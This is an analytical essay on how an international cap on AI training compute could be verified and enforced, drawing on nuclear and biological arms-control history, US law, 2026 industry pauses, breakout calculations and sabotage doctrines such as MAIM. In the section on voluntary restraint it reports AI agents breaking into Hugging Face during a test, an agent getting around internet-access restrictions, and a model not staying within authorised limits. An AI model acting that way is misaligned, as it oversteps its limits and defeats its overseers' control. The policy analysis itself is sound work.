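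The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. It counted a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, so a Soviet SS-18 counted as ten whatever it carried. The count was less accurate for bombers, since one without long-range cruise missiles counted as a single warhead however many bombs it could carry. But both sides knew exactly how to calculate the total. They exchanged lists of their weapons, notified each other when they moved them, and sent inspectors to check the lists. Both reached the limits by the 2001 deadline.

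Its successor, New START, counted the actual warheads on deployed missiles. Inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year, and the two countries carried out 328 in total. It limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, so a few inspections covered a useful share.

The MIRI summary of verification methods suggests similar visits to count the chips in data centres and examine them for tampering. START-style lists, notices of movement and surprise inspections would suit a chip registry well. But there are at least 20 million AI chips in the world, and counting them doesn't reveal what they compute.

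These inspection systems worked only while both governments were willing to stay in the treaties and let inspectors in. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing a missile that violated it. New START was due to expire in February 2021, but the two countries extended it by five years, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* reports. Its inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's system for sharing information, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Finke notes that Russia blamed American violations. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

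### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It sets no numerical limits and has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American suspicions remained unproven until Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

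Inspection would have been difficult because a fermentation tank can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The War on the Rocks essay adds that later talks on a verification system also failed because of disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. Finke counts 189 parties to the convention, and none has used its right to withdraw. A state gives up little by staying in a treaty when nobody can check whether it complies. A ban on AI research would be similarly hard to check.

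### Why inspection can prevent an agreement

Coe and Vaynman offer a general explanation for when states accept inspection. Inspectors must learn enough to detect cheating, but what they learn may also help their own country in a war or an arms race. In the authors' mathematical model, one state promises not to arm and the other watches it. An agreement that relies only on spies and satellites can work if

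δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of the agreement to the two states, G is how much better off a successful cheater is than one that faces punishment, k is the cost of an attempt, and δ discounts later benefits. The left side is what a cheater risks losing, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

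If cheating is quick or brings a large advantage, τ must be high. Better training methods would raise the τ required under a fixed compute cap, because a violator could build a stronger model with the same hidden chips. More inspection raises τ, but it also gives the inspectors' government more to gain from breaking the agreement and using what they learned. An agreement is therefore possible only if the inspection needed to deter cheating is no more than the inspected state can safely allow.

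A state may resist inspection even when it has no weapons programme to hide, as Iraq did. It had stopped its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors' visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to an office that handled both weapons secrets and his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

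Inspections can also reveal a country's weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have exposed its low stocks of military supplies. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A government that has exaggerated its AI capacity could have a similar reason to keep inspectors out of its data centres.

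The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, no matter how tempting it was to cheat. That conclusion depends on simplifying assumptions, including that inspectors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state. The telemetry detector for AI training mistook 3% of other work for training, so a real agreement would also have to survive false alarms. The paper's historical evidence is more persuasive because it covers three very different settings, although historians can usually find several reasons why a negotiation failed.

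Domestic politics is one of those other reasons. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that changes of leadership and social unrest can make arms control possible. The INF Treaty fits this argument fairly well, because Soviet policy on inspection changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

### Why better analysis may make this harder

AI could make inspection less intrusive, for example by reading a company's logs and reporting only violations. The War on the Rocks essay argues that AI could also make inspection more intrusive, because the same analysis can extract secrets from data that looks harmless. The essay's example is an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without capping their size.

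Under such an agreement, repeated reports on total chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken or idle chips could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and research papers to estimate when the next model will be ready. A government also has to consider what a rival could learn later by using future AI systems to analyse stored data. If the government shares less, the other side becomes less certain that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement there can demand stricter checks.

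The essay proposes "filterable" monitoring, in which the equipment would separate evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected country could check what the other side had collected and kept. Under New START, cloth or hard covers on the warheads did this. AI training would require secure chips or trusted devices, and the essay acknowledges that nobody knows whether these would work against a state. The essay's warning is plausible but untested, because no country has yet shared such data under a treaty. Governments could reduce the risk by sharing only a yes-or-no result for each data centre and deleting the underlying records, but this would make suspicious results harder to investigate.

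### How compute compares with weapons

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared states' efforts to control 24 military technologies. They looked at how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and businesses use each technology. States have had the most success with technologies such as long-range missiles, which are easy to recognise and have few other uses. Almost no agreements cover technologies that are widely used and hard to tell apart from civilian ones, such as drones and cyber weapons.

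The table applies these ideas to compute. Missiles are those of the SALT period, and Finke supplies the construction times for data centres.

| | Battleships | Long-range missiles | Fissile material | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | High, in open shipyards | High in silos, low on trucks | High for reactors, lower for small enrichment plants | High for large sites, low for small ones and for what chips compute |
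| Civilian use | None | Space launches | Power, medicine and research | Most of its use |
| Number of holders | Five treaty powers and a few others | Two superpowers and a few others | Nine nuclear-armed states; about 30 countries with power reactors | A few giant companies and thousands of smaller owners |
| Rate of improvement | Slow, over decades | Warheads per American launcher up about 20% a year in the 1970s | None in the material itself | Methods 3 to 6 times as efficient each year |
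| Time to build | About three years or more | About two years for a field of silos | Several years for a large plant | 4 to 12 months for a frontier data centre |

Compute most closely resembles the weapons during manufacture, since leading AI chips come from fewer factories than warships did. Inspectors tracking the chips would count physical objects, as START inspectors did, and could tolerate small errors under a high cap. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that limiting a state to 100 nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less under the higher limit.

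The history of these treaties also suggests that negotiators can correct a bad measure. They extended the caps to cruisers in 1930 and to MIRVs in 1979, and in 1991 they assigned each missile a number of warheads. But these corrections took between 7 and 19 years, and a fixed compute cap at today's frontier might remain effective for only two and a half to four years.

The analogy is weaker for the use of chips, because a battleship, unlike a chip, can't switch to civilian work from one week to the next. The War on the Rocks essay places computing between missiles and biotechnology because chips are visible, but the work they do is hard to classify and mixed with commercial and military secrets. As more businesses and armed forces depend on AI, computing will probably move closer to the technologies that states have failed to control.

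Fissile material limits are a poor guide to how quickly a compute limit would become outdated. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb, and that figure doesn't shrink the way the compute needed to reach a given AI capability does, by about threefold a year.

The reward for cheating may also differ between arms and AI. One extra battleship or missile rarely changed the balance between large powers, and a state could respond by building its own. The owner of a finished AI model can copy it in minutes and run it on many chips at once. If a small lead in AI could become a permanent advantage, the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring, and the others would have a strong reason to cheat. If leads are temporary, the leader and the others all have more to gain from an agreement. Much of the dispute over whether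 arms control is a useful model for AI therefore depends on a forecast of whether leads in the technology will last.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states would limit weapons they consider essential to their goals. It also argues that the United States tends to avoid confronting violators to protect the negotiating process. The INF Treaty gives this argument some support, because the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but didn't withdraw from the treaty until 2019. In those five years, a developer could complete 18 forbidden training runs of 100 days each, one after another.

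## Who would punish a breach, and whether the threat would work

Inspectors can report a breach of a compute cap, but someone else has to stop the training run or punish the developer. Inside one country, courts and police can do this if the law lets them. No court or police force could force the United States or China to comply, so an agreement between them would depend on what each could threaten to do to the other.

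### What US law allows now

No federal law gives an agency clear power to halt a training run because of its size. But on 12 June 2026 the Trump administration's Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and in July the administration approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. Trump's executive order of 2 June stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

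These measures affected the release of models, not their training. Export law covers transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals, and a public website is open to both, but training a model in Texas isn't an export. The Commerce Department could still disrupt a training run, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign researcher counts as an export even inside the United States, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. The Defense Production Act also lets the president direct contracts and materials for national defence, and President Biden used it to make companies report large training runs. Using either law to ban a run would require a very broad reading of it, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

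A durable cap would therefore need a new law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It worries that an administration could use a secret, informal power to favour one company over another. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes legal authority, beyond current law, to block a model's deployment. Amodei later proposed letting regulators block internal training as well, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

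In June 2026 OpenAI published a framework for federal regulation that would override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the framework specifies this override in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. A compute cap is easier to write into law than a standard of acceptable risk, but enforcing it would still require officials who could check a developer's FLOP count during the training run.

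### Evaluators, fines and personal liability

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that outside evaluators with employee-like access check whether each frontier company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. He cites as a precedent the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic.

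By law, bank supervisors' agencies can remove a bank's managers, take away its licence or order it to stop a practice. An evaluator invited by an AI company can report a breach, but the company can ignore the report or end the arrangement. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* makes a similar complaint about testing and audits, which the major developers already accept in some form without facing clear consequences for a bad result.

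The usual penalty for a breach is a fine, and existing fines are tiny compared with the value of a lead in AI. New York's law allows up to $3 million for a repeated violation, which is about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in 40 minutes, based on an estimate of nearly $10 billion in one quarter. Anthropic proposes penalties that depend on a company's global revenue and rise with each violation. The EU's AI Act already ties fines to revenue, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. If it thought it had a 50% chance of avoiding the fine, its expected loss would be $750 million, and a lead of several months over its rivals could easily be worth more.

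Executives may take the threat of prison more seriously than a fine on their company. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American chief executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can face up to 20 years in prison. Congress could similarly require executives to certify that no training run exceeded the cap. Prosecutors would have to prove that the executive knew the statement was false, so companies would have a reason to keep their executives badly informed unless the law also required them to investigate.

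Civil lawsuits add some pressure, and Amodei argues that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from them. thezvi agrees but doubts that liability is enough on its own. Liability is particularly weak as a way to enforce a compute cap, because courts normally award damages after someone has suffered harm, and a forbidden model could give its owner a large lead without having harmed anyone.

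An order to stop is therefore much more useful than any of these penalties. A government can shut down a data centre on its own territory within hours, and no company could resist for long. Domestic enforcement depends mostly on detecting the training run in time and on the government's willingness to act against a company it may regard as a national asset.

### What voluntary restraint achieved in 2026

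Developers did slow down at times in 2026 without a law requiring it. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

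Giving up a planned release was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI had urgent faults to fix, so these pauses are weak evidence of whether it would stop when its systems seemed to be working. Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer but released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later.

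Anthropic's later delay is a better test, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The company moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect its models' weights against theft and improve the models' alignment. Mathur reports that it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so six weeks is about a quarter of his lowest estimate.

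Outsiders could check very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pre-training begins. Anthropic also decides when the safety work is good enough to proceed. According to the post, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading. This is the best public evidence that the delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It doesn't show how much research continued on smaller runs, or whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

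Customers noticed little difference from the delay. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning when news of the delay spread. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have been unrelated to the delay. A delay in one pre-training run can also leave post-training, experiments and sales unaffected. Embedded evaluators could confirm such a delay by reading the cluster's logs, but they couldn't make the company extend it.

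### Why the White House Accord binds no one

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page text has no force of law, sets no penalty and contains no compute cap.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* explains why the Accord's wording matters. Its author negotiated agreements for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States for security risks. By law, such agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable, so they state what a company "will" or "shall" do. The Accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, so a company that adopts none of them hasn't broken a promise. The companies' one commitment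 is to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

Those meetings may still be useful, because Congress or a regulator could later make the standards compulsory. But the Accord doesn't change the companies' commercial reasons to keep advancing, and a company that slows down has no assurance that the other five will do the same.

### Antitrust law and the companies behind the leaders

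A binding agreement among the companies themselves would run into antitrust law. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports that four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in mid-September. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that paid subscriptions will improve more slowly as a result.

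The customers will have to show there was an agreement. Company leaders had publicly supported a slowdown, but a company may lawfully decide to slow down on its own, even if it hopes others will follow. If the court finds an agreement, a safety motive may not make it lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. It held that antitrust law does not accept the defense that competition itself is harmful.

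Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Companies can lobby for a law, and they can't be punished for obeying a valid federal cap. The suit therefore threatens a private slowdown much more than a legal limit, although it may make companies more cautious about discussing how either would work.

Smaller developers object to a slowdown for a related reason. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, told WKAR that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. He argues that if everyone had to stop, whoever had the strongest model that day would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, expects that rivals shut out this way would have to sell to a leader or close. Nick Frosst, a co-founder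 of the Canadian company Cohere, objects in particular to a slowdown that the leading companies arrange in private.

The strength of this objection depends on how the limit is designed. Halting all training would preserve the gap, as would freezing every company's budget at its current level. A cap on the FLOP used in a single training run would stop the leaders first and let the institute use its six months to catch up. But if the cap were far below the frontier, the leaders could keep using models that newcomers would not be allowed to train. A government could reduce this advantage by requiring the leaders to license their older models to competitors, but that would spread the most capable models more widely.

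### When a threat deters a state

A state considering a secret or open breach will compare what it could gain with what it could lose. The threat deters it if

gain from cheating < chance of timely detection × penalty.

"Timely" means early enough for others to act before the forbidden model is finished:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time.

To deter a breach, the penalty must be more than twice the gain if others have a 50% chance of detecting the breach in time, and more than ten times the gain if the chance is 10%. Deterrence depends on the penalty that the cheater expects, so a threat that nobody believes does not deter.

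A government that expected a forbidden model to give it lasting military superiority might accept almost any penalty, because it could use the model to escape the consequences. Others would then have to stop the training run instead of punishing it afterwards. Amodei, quoted by WKAR, similarly thinks an agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that a breach would not be "militarily existential". Better verification raises the chance of detection, and a more modest agreement lowers the gain from cheating.

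### A state that seizes its own monitored chips

A state can break an agreement without hidden chips by expelling the inspectors and using the chips they were monitoring. North Korea did this with nuclear material. It expelled inspectors at the end of 2002, took spent reactor fuel that they had kept under seal, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

Suppose a state has 500,000 H100s in monitored data centres under a cap of 10^26 FLOP. This is less than a fifth of the compute that ChinaTalk attributed to China in April 2026. The state needs two weeks to remove the monitoring devices and restore fast connections between the chips. At 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips then perform about 2.1×10^25 FLOP a day. A run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the cap, takes

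14 days + 10^27 ÷ (2.1×10^25 per day) ≈ 61 days.

| Size of the run | Training time | Time from seizure to the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 hour | 14 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5 days | 19 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 47 days | 61 days |
| 5×10^27 FLOP | 234 days | 248 days |

Everyone would learn of this breach on the first day, so the chance of detection is close to 100%. But other governments would have only two months to agree on a response and make it work, whereas the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed for a breakout time of about a year. Eight-bit arithmetic would halve the training time, while post-training and failed attempts would lengthen it.

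Breakout time also shrinks over the course of the agreement. If legal or secret research makes methods three times as efficient each year, after two years the state could reach the same capability with about 1.1×10^26 FLOP, and the 61 days would fall to 19. If the state had also bought more chips for permitted work, the training itself would take less than five days.

Negotiators could lengthen breakout time by limiting how many chips each country holds or placing some in third countries. Offline licences could also help if several governments had to approve each renewal. If the chips in the example had 30-day licences, renewed the day before the seizure, the state could train for only about 15 days and complete almost a third of the run of 10^27 FLOP. This limit assumes that the lock would withstand more than four weeks of the state's attempts to break it.

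### Responses short of force

The other members could withdraw from the agreement and resume training themselves. This threat is believable because carrying it out needs no one's permission and harms nobody directly. If they have as many chips as the violator and react within a week, the violator gains only about a week's lead, which may be too little to justify the breach. But to react that fast, the others would have to keep staff, code and data ready for a large run, which would shorten everyone's breakout time.

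The threat is much weaker if governments signed because they thought the forbidden models could kill everyone, since they would be threatening to build those same models. People who see a cap mainly as a way to prevent an arms race can rely on this threat more than people who share MIRI's view of superintelligence.

Governments could also deny the violator chips and services. Cloud companies can switch off rented chips the same day, and ChinaTalk estimates that chips abroad make up about a third of the compute that China can use for its most advanced models. A ban on new chip sales would work more slowly, because the seized chips would keep running for years and the violator would need few spare parts in the first two months.

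Broader trade and financial sanctions can impose large costs, but usually take years to do so, and they didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. China and the United States could also both retaliate. When the US restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China had only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Joint sanctions by the two countries would be far more effective against a smaller country, which would depend on one of them for its chips.

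### Sabotage and force in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft treaty allows much harsher measures. Members with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence may take "protective actions". Outside emergencies, they should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, they may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips, or use military force to destroy the hardware.

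The draft is meant to keep any attack limited. Members must explain publicly which activity they are trying to stop and what would end the action, and they may not use the action as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. Other members should not treat a properly limited action as a provocation. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and help the others confirm that it won't be able to build dangerous AI afterwards, and it can still face protective actions after it leaves.

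These provisions also apply to countries that never joined, but the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and a treaty can't remove that protection from a state outside it. The United States, China and Russia could each veto an authorisation. The clause against treating an attack as provocation would also probably be weakest when a member's own data centres are attacked, because its government would have strong reason to dispute the evidence.

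Sabotage and bombing have delayed weapons programmes before, with mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then started a larger and more secret programme. Temporary damage may be more useful against a training run than it was against these programmes, because a delay of a few months could be enough to defeat a 61-day breakout. The attack would have to come before the violator finishes the model and copies it to other sites.

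### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that such threats could restrain the great powers even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their theory "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their theory, no state would try to dominate the others through AI, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

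The authors describe several levels of escalation. A rival would start by spying, then covertly interfere with training, for example by corrupting data or code. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres' power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. To keep the threat from causing a wider war, the authors suggest making these steps clear in advance and building large data centres away from cities. They believe the great powers are already in a similar position, because frontier projects are large, visible and hard to defend.

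In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can recognise, whereas under MAIM it has to attack first, based on a forecast of what a rival's model will be able to do. It may act too late, when the model already exists, or so early that it starts a war over a project that was never going to succeed.

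David Abecassis of MIRI, a co-author of the draft treaty, made a related criticism in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Under MAIM, a central danger sign is AI systems that rapidly improve their successors, but he argues that this red line is too vague and may come too late. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't require perfect information or precise red lines, and that the alternatives also have serious weaknesses.

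That reply is partly persuasive, since governments have lived with ambiguous nuclear threats for decades. But automated research makes the timing problem worse, because much of the progress could happen inside data centres that look unchanged from outside. A compute cap would help, because if a country expelled inspectors or exceeded a stated FLOP limit, governments would have a clearer and earlier reason to act than a guess about a model's abilities. MAIM and a treaty could therefore support each other, though the treaty would have to limit hidden compute well enough that governments trusted the warnings it produced.

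Preparing for sabotage is also risky in peacetime. To disable a data centre within days, a state would probably need access to its systems beforehand, and the other side might find the intrusion and take it for the start of an attack. AI agents that escape their operators' control are another danger. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that such an agent in sensitive infrastructure wasn't a deliberate attack. A direct line between the two governments could help them do that even if they never agree on a cap.

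### Where the United States and China stand

The two governments have agreed to set up such a line. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At their Washington summit that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives the date as 27 November.

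On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he planned for the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep people in control, and warn each other of serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel for these warnings was working yet. A week later there was still no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

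Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed AI should not make major military decisions on its own. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

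None of the publicly reported agendas includes a limit on compute, chips or training budgets. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations on AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

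Some Americans want their government to go further. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has called for a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models until both countries can ensure that people remain in control. The Institute for Progress, a think tank wary of slowing AI without clear evidence of danger, more modestly proposes using the talks to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways to verify them, before the two governments decide whether any limit is necessary. It also recommends building a fully verifiable data centre with industry, and improving the ability of US intelligence agencies to monitor compute without China's help.
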